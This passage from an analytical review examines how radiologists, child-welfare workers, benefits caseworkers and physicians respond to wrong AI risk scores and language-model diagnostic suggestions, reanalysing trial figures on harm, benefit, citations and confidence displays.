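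This matters most for the ranked list, which has the most striking result. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages people from thinking of others, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the correct diagnosis was second on the list in three of the seven cases. Some of the first items may have been nearly correct. In the published example, the patient had a melanoma of the eye that had spread. The list began with "metastatic carcinoma", whereas the step-by-step answer named ocular melanoma. The researchers accepted only fully correct diagnoses, so a radiologist who followed a vague first item could be marked wrong despite understanding most of the case.

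Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove the effect of GPT-4's accuracy. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But the advantage disappeared when they kept only the cases where the three outputs were all correct or all incorrect. In those cases, radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the short answer. With scores that high, GPT-4 must have been right on nearly all of these cases, so they provide very little evidence about how radiologists respond to its errors.

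Kayser and colleagues provide the better evidence on whether fluent text makes a wrong answer more harmful, because their participants saw the same model's predictions with and without the text. Their results suggest that it can, at least for non-specialists and when most of the text is accurate. The difference is modest and reached significance only at the 5% level in a study with many comparisons. Experienced radiologists may check the reasoning better, which would fit Spitzer and colleagues' results. Testing that would require giving radiologists the same wrong diagnosis with and without the argument for it.

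## Child-welfare workers and civil servants: professionals using scores in their own work

Most of the experiments so far gave experts wrong predictions in tests where no patient could be harmed. At a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault gave call workers wrong risk scores while they were making decisions about real children. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that the workers often disregarded those scores.

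When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send the case for investigation. In August 2016, Allegheny County introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help. For each child, one model uses administrative records to estimate the probability that the child will be living outside the home after an investigation, and another uses them to estimate the probability of another report. The tool turns each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score in the case. If any child scores at least 18 for removal from the home, the tool flags the case for mandatory investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without one.

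### Comparing the displayed score with the correct one

The fault was in the tool's database queries, which sometimes returned zero instead of the true value. As a result, the calculation could leave out a family's past contact with child welfare services. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly correct, but some were much too low or too high.

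The analysis covers 11,802 cases from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the tool's introduction. It leaves out cases without a score, cases the law required the county to investigate, and families already under investigation.

Workers sent about 45% of cases for investigation before and after the county introduced the tool, probably because the county investigates as many as it has staff for. But they chose different cases once they had the tool, so they were not simply ignoring it.

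| Cases | Sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| Correct score meets the flag threshold, before the tool | 58% |
| Correct score meets the flag threshold, with the tool | 71% |
| Tool displayed a flag | 66% |
| Tool displayed a flag by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score 11–15, other cases | around 30% |

The evidence that workers noticed errors is strongest for scores that were too low. Among cases that should have had a flag, workers sent about the same share for investigation whatever score they saw, even when the displayed score for removal was more than 12 points too low. If they had relied on the display, they would have made omission errors by missing many of these children.

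Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose score was too low and to 15% of the others. So the call workers' extra investigations seem to have gone to families with serious problems, but there is no such check on the cases they closed.

Workers were less reliable at correcting scores that were too high. Below the highest score range, they investigated these cases about as often as cases correctly given the same score. They also investigated 57% of the cases that the tool flagged by mistake. That is probably more than they would have investigated without the flag, because before the tool existed they investigated 45% of all cases and 58% of those that truly met the threshold.

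In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a longer analysis of the same hotline, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) also found a slight tendency towards automation bias when closing a case required a supervisor's approval. Workers may have followed the score without believing it, because asking a supervisor takes effort and a worker who overrules a flag may expect the blame if a child is later hurt.

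### What the workers could see

Besides seeing the score, the call workers knew what the caller had said, which the models did not use, and could open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who have never worked without a score, would check the records as carefully.

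The tool didn't show reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a list of the inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged workers from opening the original records.

The study does not estimate H because the researchers could not reproduce the fault in the earlier data, so they could not tell which cases it would have affected before the tool was introduced. Without that baseline, the 30-point difference in the last two rows of the table shows that workers had other information about risk, but not that the wrong scores had no influence. Workers who saw no score would also have investigated the riskier families more often.

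Workers investigated roughly 71% of the cases with missing flags even when the displayed score was far too low, compared with 58% before the tool was introduced. A low score is very unlikely to have caused this rise, so either the affected cases were unusual or something else had changed.

The recalculation may partly explain why workers seemed to spot errors, because it used later versions of the records. An investigation can change those records, for example by identifying a different person as the perpetrator. If the new information raised a family's recalculated score, the displayed score would seem too low and the worker would appear to have spotted the error. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that such changes affected the scores much less than the database fault did.

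### Scores that officials ignore

People can also avoid following wrong outputs by rarely relying on any output. In *How Do Human Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine Generated Risk Scores*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found that caseworkers were unlikely to change their decisions to match a risk score. When they disagreed with a score, the caseworkers said that the algorithm gave too much weight to historical data and lacked context, but they did not object to such tools on principle.

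Judges can be more dismissive of scores. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published an account of interviews with 23 criminal judges and other legal officials about a tool that predicts reoffending. The judges routinely ignored the tool's recommendations, and some officials did not know that their courts were supposed to use it.

If nobody switches to the model's answer, H and G are both zero. A low rate of following wrong outputs is therefore evidence of good judgment only if people follow correct ones more often. The hotline workers brought their decisions closer to the correct scores after the tool was introduced, so their case is more informative than one in which officials ignore the tool.

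Officials may also correct errors more in one direction than the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations that other people had miscalculated. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were too lenient and discount those that were too severe. The hotline workers, by contrast, were better at correcting scores that were too low. An average over all wrong outputs could therefore hide most of the harm.

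### Advice that fits a stereotype

Whether officials follow advice may also depend on whom it concerns. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in Dutch experiments published in 2023. Participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, which the researchers interpreted as no evidence of automation bias.

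This test measures whether people defer more to machines than to other people, not whether the advice makes them err. If a wrong prediction misled 40% of participants whether it was labeled as coming from a machine or a person, the test would show no automation bias, even though H was large. Wrong advice misled the physicians in Sánchez's review about equally under either label.

In a second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, again regardless of where the advice came from. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. A model that errs equally often for every group could therefore still harm one group more, because people would reject its mistakes about the other groups more often.

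A third experiment, with civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's evidence of selective adherence does not come from professionals. The experiment took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud and used a discriminatory algorithm to select cases. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

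There is some evidence that judges respond to risk predictions differently depending on a defendant's race. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study by Albright of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode predictions of low or moderate risk more often for Black defendants than for white ones. At the child-welfare hotline, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers differed in their willingness to follow the tool in a way that would add to racial disparities.

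People may also prefer advice that fits their own opinion of a case. In a survey experiment with a mock algorithm, 124 street-level police officers did not seem prone to automation bias, but they seemed to trust the advice selectively, when it confirmed what they already thought. If officers accept only advice they already agree with, a model will seldom lead them into new errors or correct the ones they make.

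### Does the effect depend on unfamiliar tasks?

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, suggest that automation bias appears mainly when participants have little reason to check the AI. They count nine studies that found it and four that did not. Of the nine, five recruited people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and two gave domain experts tasks unlike their own work. Three studies of experts doing realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of the bias. The four studies that found none also used experts and realistic tasks.

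Bondi and colleagues' online participants, who were paid to label photographs and had no other stake in them, fit this explanation. But the survey supports it only weakly. Its three groups add up to ten studies, not nine, and its reference lists do not match the counts. The hotline study is one of the four that found no bias, so it is not independent of the survey. Counting studies also treats them alike even if one measured H and another measured something else.

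The medical experiments show that wrong model predictions can increase experts' errors even on familiar tasks. In Taib and colleagues' study, screening readers read mammograms, as they do at work, but with the AI they missed many cancers they had found unaided. Hospital clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study also became less accurate when they saw a biased model's predictions.

However, these clinicians were taking part in studies and knew that no patient depended on their answers, so Ziadeh and Knoche could still be right that people check more carefully when the decision is real. The experiments reviewed here do not settle this. Mosier and colleagues found that holding pilots accountable made no significant difference, but those pilots were also in a simulator.

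### Benefits caseworkers and a wrong chatbot

An experiment with caseworkers included a comparison group that worked without predictions, which the hotline study lacks. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for public benefits and had an average of four years' experience. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food assistance, such as whether a client must report a cash gift as income. The researchers randomly assigned 31 to work alone and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers also chose which suggestions would be wrong, varying the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%.

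The table covers the 35 questions on which at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion. G and H are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| Questions | Number | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 10.4 | 45.3 |
| Medium | 11 | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 25.2 | 31.7 |
| Hard | 20 | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 45.3 | 9.2 |
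| All | 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 34.9 | 19.5 |

Gosciak and colleagues report an overall harm of 18 points and emphasise that wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions. Much of this pattern arises because caseworkers had more right answers to lose on those questions. Wrong suggestions reduced their right answers by about 60% on easy questions and 59% on medium ones, so they were about equally easy to mislead on both. The figure for easy questions is also probably too high, because it rests on only four questions and the researchers classified questions by the unaided group's accuracy. A question on which that group did well by chance could count as easy, which would exaggerate the drop.

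Across all 35 questions, wrong suggestions led caseworkers to err on about 51% of the questions they would otherwise have got right, and right suggestions corrected about 56% of the answers they would otherwise have got wrong. They were only slightly better at accepting good advice than at rejecting bad advice. In the Serengeti experiment, wrong predictions led lay participants to err on only about 17% of the questions they would otherwise have got right. The tasks are too different to compare the two groups directly, but wrong suggestions clearly misled the professionals too.

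Even the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53 to 73% of the time, raised caseworkers' overall scores from 49% to 57%, because G was large on the many questions that caseworkers could not answer alone. The break-even model accuracy is 36% for all 35 questions but 81% for the easy ones. A chatbot that is right 75% of the time on every kind of question would therefore raise caseworkers' overall scores but lower their scores on the easy questions.

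The caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They followed the chatbot about equally often whether its accuracy was high or low. Their years of experience were only weakly associated with their scores.

The task only partly matched the caseworkers' usual work. Gosciak and colleagues based the questions on errors found in real food-assistance cases and deliberately made them difficult. Caseworkers said about half of the questions reflected everyday situations, and only 4% of caseworkers were very familiar with the material. Some may not have been trying hard, since 37% failed a demanding attention check, but accuracy did not differ significantly between those who failed it and those who passed.

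The most important difference from the hotline may be that the researchers asked caseworkers not to use Google, chatbots or other outside help. A caseworker who doubted a suggestion could check it only against their memory of the rules, while a hotline worker could open the family's records. Gosciak and colleagues are now testing whether citations would make caseworkers more accurate, and suggest that a chatbot could quote the relevant policy. They caution that this would help only if caseworkers had the time and motivation to check the quotation.

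## Physicians given written diagnostic suggestions, including from language models

Programs that suggest diagnoses to doctors are much older than language models. One program, used at a Japanese hospital, questioned patients before they saw a doctor, wrote up their answers as a medical history and listed ten possible diagnoses. In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) gave 16 of these histories to 22 physicians, from interns to fully trained doctors, and randomly assigned half of the physicians to also see the program's list. Everyone had two minutes per patient and could write down up to three diagnoses, and an answer counted as correct if it included the right one.

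The researchers chose the cases so that the list lacked the right diagnosis in eight of the 16.

| Cases | With the list | Without the list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| List contained the right diagnosis | 84.1% | 72.7% | +11.4 points |
| List lacked the right diagnosis | 30.7% | 38.6% | −8.0 points |
| All cases | 57.4% | 56.3% | +1.1 points |

On the cases where the list lacked the right diagnosis, physicians who saw it were right 27 times out of 88, and those who didn't were right 34 times. H is therefore 8 points, but none of the differences in the table was statistically significant. With so few answers, the true H could be zero or more than 20 points. (There is also a small slip in the published figures: the totals imply 73.9% where the table has 72.7%.)

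Comparing accuracy with right and wrong outputs can be misleading because the cases may also differ in difficulty. Physicians with the list were 53 points less accurate when it lacked the right diagnosis than when it contained it. But physicians who never saw the list were also 34 points less accurate on the cases where it lacked the diagnosis, because those cases were harder. The remaining 19 points combine an 11-point gain when the list contained the diagnosis and an 8-point loss when it didn't.

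A list that lacks the right diagnosis can lead a physician to adopt a wrong one from it or to overlook the right one. Harada and colleagues counted an answer as a commission error if every diagnosis in it was a wrong one from the list. Commission errors made up 15% of all answers, 25% of interns' answers and 9% of fully trained doctors' answers. However, only three interns saw the list, and some physicians might have written the same wrong diagnoses without it.

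A second analysis, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (2021), compared physicians who saw an AI-generated list of diagnoses with physicians who did not. When the list lacked the right diagnosis, 56.1% of the diagnoses from physicians who saw it were on the list, as were 39.9% of the diagnoses from physicians who had not seen it. The list therefore seems to have changed about 16% of the diagnoses, far fewer than the 56% that matched it.

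Accuracy fell by only half as much, probably because physicians could give three answers. Across all 16 cases, the list affected their third choice most and their first choice least. A physician who fills the last space with a wrong diagnosis from the list loses no accuracy if the right one is already written above it.

Interns' diagnoses shifted most towards the list, matching it 27 percentage points more often when they could see it, compared with 7 points for fully trained doctors. Most interns said they looked at the list soon after reading the case, while most of the others said they thought of their own diagnoses first.

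### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested whether doctors with AI training would catch a language model's mistakes. They ran the trial in Pakistan in 2025 and published it in NEJM AI, after a preprint titled *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

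Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. They could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and could also use conventional reference sources. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

The 22 physicians in the control group received the language model's recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. The trial's record, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

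Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from. According to the registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), participants earned points for naming plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, their top diagnosis and their proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three vignettes | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
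|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

Both groups diagnosed the same six patients, so differences in case difficulty do not explain the gap, though they might in the mammography experiment. The errors in the advice clearly made a difference, even though participants were free to ignore it and look things up.

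But the control group had error-free advice, so the gap combines H with G, and the trial does not show that flawed advice is worse than no advice.

The averages appear to cover all six vignettes. If the two groups did equally well on the three without planted errors, the group with flawed advice must have scored about 62% on the other three, and the control group roughly 85%. The gap is large, but these physicians might have scored less than 62% with no advice.

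An earlier trial by the same group suggests that this is possible. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* involved 60 physicians who had also had AI training. According to Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, those with a language model scored 71.4% and those without one scored 42.6%. The vignettes may have been harder in the earlier trial, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, a recommendation with the wrong diagnosis can contain useful findings and sensible next steps, which also earn points, so the 14 points don't measure the harm done by using ChatGPT.

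### Does AI training protect doctors?

In the flawed-advice trial, physicians with 20 hours of training were still misled by a model's errors. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because all the physicians had it. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or more.

All 60 physicians in the earlier trial had training, so its large gain measures the effect of giving doctors the model, not the effect of training them to use it. Bentegeac and colleagues nevertheless cite that gain as a sign that preparing doctors makes AI more useful to them.

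A doctor who learns through training to write better prompts will get better answers and may come to trust them more, which would raise G and possibly H. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to training, then have some doctors in each group work alone and give the rest the same right and wrong advice. Qazi and colleagues instead went on to test whether confidence signals would further protect trained physicians.

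Trust and experience are poor substitutes for such evidence. In the Japanese study, physicians who said they trusted the system made commission errors in 19.8% of answers, compared with 8.8% among the other physicians. The difference was not quite statistically significant, and it doesn't show that teaching physicians to distrust a system would reduce their errors. Physicians who are confident in their own diagnoses may both trust the system less and need it less.

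### Would a colleague's mistake have the same effect?

In a reply to the flawed-advice trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from a human colleague has the same effect. If they are right, the physicians' errors show that bad advice misleads people, but not that advice from a machine affects them differently.

The trial can't be used to test this objection, because nobody in it received advice from a person. The available evidence mostly supports Zwaan and colleagues. Physicians in the experiment Sánchez describes and participants in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiment responded similarly to advice whether they thought it came from a machine or a person.

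However, those experiments changed only the source of the advice. A real colleague might hesitate, say they have seen only two such cases, or suggest asking someone else. A language model may present a wrong diagnosis as fluently as a right one. Sánchez considers it plausible that this fluency makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested it directly. Kayser and colleagues came fairly close to testing it. They found that written explanations made wrong AI suggestions more harmful than heatmaps did, but they did not compare the model's text with a colleague's.

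Even if doctors respond to a model's advice exactly as they do to a colleague's, they may receive advice from the model far more often. Suppose a doctor asks a colleague about five patients in every 100, and the colleague is wrong about one of them. A model that gives advice on all 100 and is wrong about ten exposes ten times as many patients to bad advice, even though its error rate is half the colleague's. It also gives good advice about 90 patients instead of four, so the doctor may well do better overall, but the advice would still cause many more errors.

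The objection matters for training because, if doctors are too ready to accept advice in general, practice in checking suggested diagnoses may help more than a course on how language models work. A hospital deciding whether to install the model needs to know how many mistakes its doctors would make with and without it. Whether a colleague could have caused the same mistakes matters little to that decision.

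### Mistakes that doctors and models share

A later trial indicates more directly what doctors would have done alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors from Madrid's public health service each saw 20 simulated patients, which were voice programs running on GPT-4o. The doctors spoke to the patients, asked for examination results, and then submitted up to three diagnoses.

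In 140 randomly assigned consultations, a separate AI assistant listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform. In the other 120, the doctors saw none of this, but the researchers ran the assistant in the background to record what it would have suggested.

The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the assisted consultations. In 29 of them (56.9%), the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion. Measuring how often the assistant misled doctors requires a comparison group, because some doctors might have made the same wrong diagnosis without it.

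In the unassisted consultations, the suggestion that doctors never saw was wrong 47 times, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 19 of these (40.4%). Doctors and models evidently make some of the same mistakes independently. An unusual case of one disease can look like a typical case of another and mislead both. The assistant also worked only from the conversation, so if a doctor forgot to ask about a symptom, both lacked that information.

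If the assisted doctors would have made the same mistakes at the same rate, about 21 of their 29 matching diagnoses would have occurred anyway. The assistant would then have caused about eight. As a share of the cases in which doctors would not otherwise have given the assistant's answer, this is

(56.9 − 40.4) / (100 − 40.4) = 28%.

This is a net switch rate, as in the Serengeti experiment. The same calculation gives 27% for the Japanese physicians, although that figure covers every diagnosis they wrote, not just the first. In both experiments, counting matches alone would have at least roughly doubled the apparent influence of the advice.

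The difference between assisted and unassisted doctors was not statistically significant. After adjustment it was 17.0 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8), which is compatible with either no harm or a large harm. A trial would need about 140 wrong suggestions in each condition, nearly three times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

A doctor whose diagnosis matches a wrong suggestion might have given a different wrong diagnosis without it, so a match does not always mean that a right answer was lost. Cusacovich and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for wrong suggestions, but it can be calculated from their counts, assuming that every first diagnosis that matched a right suggestion was right.

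| Doctor's first diagnosis when the suggestion was wrong | Unassisted (47) | Assisted (51) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the wrong suggestion | 19 (40.4%) | 29 (56.9%) |
| Right | 14 (29.8%) | 6 (11.8%) |
| Wrong in another way | 14 (29.8%) | 16 (31.4%) |

On these figures, H is 18 points. When the assistant's suggestion was correct, doctors were right in 64.4% of consultations if it was hidden and 82.0% if they could see it, so G is 17.6 points by the same method. The assistant was right in a little over 60% of consultations, above the break-even accuracy of about 51%, which is consistent with the small overall improvement in doctors' first diagnoses, from 50.8% to 56.4%. The estimate of H is very rough because the two groups had only six and 14 right answers.

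The doctors scored higher when all three of their diagnoses counted. The correct diagnosis was among the three in 75% of assisted consultations and 65% of unassisted ones, a statistically significant difference after adjustment. As in the Japanese study, a doctor who ranks a wrong suggestion first can still rank the correct diagnosis second. The patient's safety then depends on whether the doctor orders tests for both.

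Shared mistakes also make agreement less reassuring. When an unassisted doctor's first diagnosis matched the assistant's hidden suggestion, it was right in 47 of 66 consultations (71%), compared with 61% for the assistant on its own. A doctor who sees that the AI has reached the same conclusion should therefore be only slightly more confident, even if the doctor reached it first.

### Limits of the primary-care trial

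The comparison of wrong suggestions isn't fully randomised, because the assistant responded to the conversation as it unfolded and its suggestions could change which questions the doctor asked. An assisted doctor who followed a good prompt from the assistant might have helped it to correct itself, and the consultation would then no longer have counted as one with a wrong suggestion. The wrong suggestions that remained could have been harder to spot than those in the unassisted consultations. A cleaner design would show a fixed wrong suggestion to some doctors and hide it from others.

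The assistant appeared to help doctors most on the hardest cases, but they were 7.7 points less accurate with it on the easiest quarter. This pattern resembles the benefits caseworkers' results and has the same weakness, because Cusacovich and colleagues also used the unassisted group's accuracy to decide which cases were easy.

Unassisted doctors also had no access to the reference works, colleagues or internet they would have in a real clinic. This probably exaggerates the assistant's benefit, and Cusacovich and colleagues advise against treating their results as a comparison with ordinary care. They deliberately chose difficult cases. One of the three researchers works for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, but the physicians who judged the diagnoses did not know which consultations had been assisted.

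Counting hidden matches would be useful in other experiments. For example, the rates at which radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues include cases in which they would have given the same diagnosis without help. The experiment's unaided group would make it possible to subtract those cases.

### Trials in which few doctors abandoned a right answer

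Other trials from 2026 seem to show that language models rarely mislead doctors. Bentegeac and colleagues gave 97 clinicians, most of them kidney specialists, up to ten complex cases. They randomly assigned 44 to work without AI. The other 53 answered each case, saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could then revise their answer.

Clinicians with AI included the right diagnosis among their three choices 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for those without. After seeing a right suggestion, clinicians corrected 85 of 178 wrong answers. Only one of 69 right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion.

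The 69 answers seem too large a denominator for the rate of harmful switches. About a quarter of first answers in the AI group were right, which would be roughly 70 if the trial's 556 answers were split evenly between the groups. The 69 therefore probably include almost every right first answer, even those where GPT-5's suggestion was also right and could not have misled anyone. GPT-5 alone was right 77.1% of the time. If it was right equally often on these 69, it was wrong on only about 16, and one harmful switch in 16 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to 30%.

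Before they saw any suggestion, clinicians in the AI group were right 25.4% of the time, 12 percentage points below clinicians who worked without AI. The gap could be partly chance, but people who know that a suggestion is coming may put less effort into a first attempt. The rise from 25.4% to 57.5% would then overstate the benefit, and the 20-point difference from the no-AI group is a safer estimate.

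Lower effort on the first guess could also hide harm. A clinician who would have found the right diagnosis alone might guess hastily because help is on the way, then accept a wrong suggestion. Both answers would be wrong, so the case would not count as a harmful switch. The overall comparison with the separate no-AI group includes this loss, but Bentegeac and colleagues do not report that comparison for the cases where GPT-5 was wrong.

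The benefit also depends on what the comparison group could use. Bentegeac and colleagues note that their no-AI group had no alternative resources. In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, the comparison group had conventional resources, and access to a language model raised scores by only two points, which was not statistically significant.

*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports an even more favourable result. Physicians gave 1,680 diagnoses before and after help from a language model. They corrected 435 wrong answers and changed none of their 808 right answers to wrong ones. This is reassuring about that model on those cases, but it is little evidence of how physicians respond to errors unless the model was often wrong when they were right. Physicians who diagnose the same patient twice would also normally contradict themselves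 occasionally, so the absence of right-to-wrong changes suggests that they were adding to their first answers rather than starting again.

In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), individual physicians corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong diagnoses with AI help, but they sometimes replaced a right diagnosis with the AI's wrong one.

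### Citations and wrong advice

Trial results may differ partly because the advice seems better supported in some trials than in others. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and with a language model that cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with the model. Three physicians judged whether the citations supported the model's answers, and participants responded very differently depending on whether they did.

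| Model's answer | Adopted right advice after a wrong answer | Adopted wrong advice after a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without a supporting citation | 34% | 8% |
| With a supporting citation | 77% | 65% |

The second column is calculated from the published rates at which physicians resisted wrong advice, 92% without a supporting citation and 35% with one.

Supporting citations made physicians more willing to change their answers but much less selective about when to do so. In disagreements where either the physician or the model is right, advice without a supporting citation helps physicians on balance if the model is right more than 19% of the time. With a supporting citation, the model has to be right more than 46% of the time. A model that is right in most of these disagreements would still do more good with supporting citations, because physicians accept much more of its correct advice,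 but patients would be at far greater risk when its advice is wrong.

The researchers did not assign citations at random, so the experiment does not prove that the citations themselves caused the change. A wrong answer that has a real source behind it may simply be more believable. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the caseworkers' chatbot, which Gosciak and colleagues hope to improve with citations. A quotation from the rules helps caseworkers who check whether it applies to their client, but those who check only that it supports the chatbot's answer could find that it does and still be wrong.

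## Confidence displays and warnings

Supporting citations made physicians more willing to follow a language model whether it was right or wrong. A confidence display, by contrast, is meant to help people follow the reliable predictions and check the doubtful ones by showing how likely each prediction is to be right.

To reduce the harm from wrong predictions, a confidence display must be calibrated, meaning that predictions shown with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It must also show lower confidence for wrong predictions than for right ones, and people must act differently when it shows low confidence.

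### Why calibration is not enough

If a perfectly calibrated model makes 1,000 predictions at 90% confidence, 900 will be right and 100 will be wrong. The display shows 90% for all of them, so users can't tell from it which are wrong.

Now suppose the model gives 97% on 800 of the cases and 62% on the other 200. It is still calibrated and still right on 900 cases (776 + 124), but 76 of its 100 errors are among the 200 low-confidence cases. Someone who double-checks only those 200 could catch most of the errors.

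The display can also help people decide whose answer to keep when they disagree with the model. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the model's confidence is c, the person's unaided accuracy is u, and their errors are unrelated. The model is then right in this share of disagreements:

c(1 − u) / [c(1 − u) + (1 − c)u].

The share is above one half when c is greater than u. A person who is right 75% of the time should therefore follow the model when it shows 97% confidence and keep their own answer when it shows 62%. They would then get 776 + 150 = 926 of 1,000 cases right, or 92.6%, compared with 90% if they copied the model every time.

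Even this ideal reader is misled by all 24 errors shown at 97%, although they would have got 18 of those cases right alone. Their accuracy on all 100 wrong predictions falls from 75% to 57%, so H is 18 points even though they have no automation bias. H could be higher for a less careful reader, because a figure of 97% may persuade someone who would have doubted the prediction without it.

Developers can fix poor calibration more easily than they can fix scores that don't separate right predictions from wrong ones. If predictions shown with 95% confidence are right only 80% of the time, the developer can display 80% instead. But changing the displayed number can't separate right and wrong predictions that received the same score.

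A low confidence figure also helps little if people have no other way to find the answer, as was the case for the benefits caseworkers in Gosciak and colleagues' experiment.

### A traffic light for diagnostic advice

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a confidence display on 72 physicians with AI training. In the group's earlier trial, physicians had scored 14 points lower with flawed advice than with error-free advice. In the new trial, all the physicians diagnosed six vignettes and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. For three of the vignettes, the advice contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

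The control group saw only the advice. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and a rating of the advice on each case. The rating, shown as a number and a traffic light, was the average confidence of three language models from different developers.

The trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, under the same title, lists the three raters as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of them was also the model that gave the advice. Under the registered plan, the light was red if their average rating fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was higher but under 100%, and green at 100%.

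If the benchmark accuracy were 80%, for instance, ratings of 95%, 90% and 40% would average 75% and turn the light red. Ratings of 95%, 95% and 55% would average about 82% and turn it orange, although one model's confidence was low.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The cues seem to have helped, though the size of the benefit is uncertain.

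It is less clear that the gain came from the vignettes with flawed advice. The 7.6 points are an average over all six vignettes. If the cues made no difference on the three with correct advice, they raised scores on the three with flawed advice by about 15 points. But if the cues made physicians more careful in general, the gain could have been similar on all six and had little to do with automation bias.

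The average could also hide a loss. Suppose the cues raised scores by 20 points where the advice was flawed but lowered them by 5 where it was correct, because physicians came to doubt good advice. The average gain in the trial would be 7.5 points, almost exactly what Qazi and colleagues found. In a clinic where only one piece of advice in ten was wrong, the same responses would change the average score by

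0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 5 = −2.5 points.

The registered plan includes a comparison of the effect across the different signals, which would help to distinguish these possibilities.

The 14-point loss in the earlier trial included the missing benefit of right advice, which a red light cannot restore, and the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The cues therefore did not necessarily remove about half of that loss. The 7.6 points could be nearly all of the harm that a warning can undo, or much less than half.

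### Which cue helped, and what if the light is wrong?

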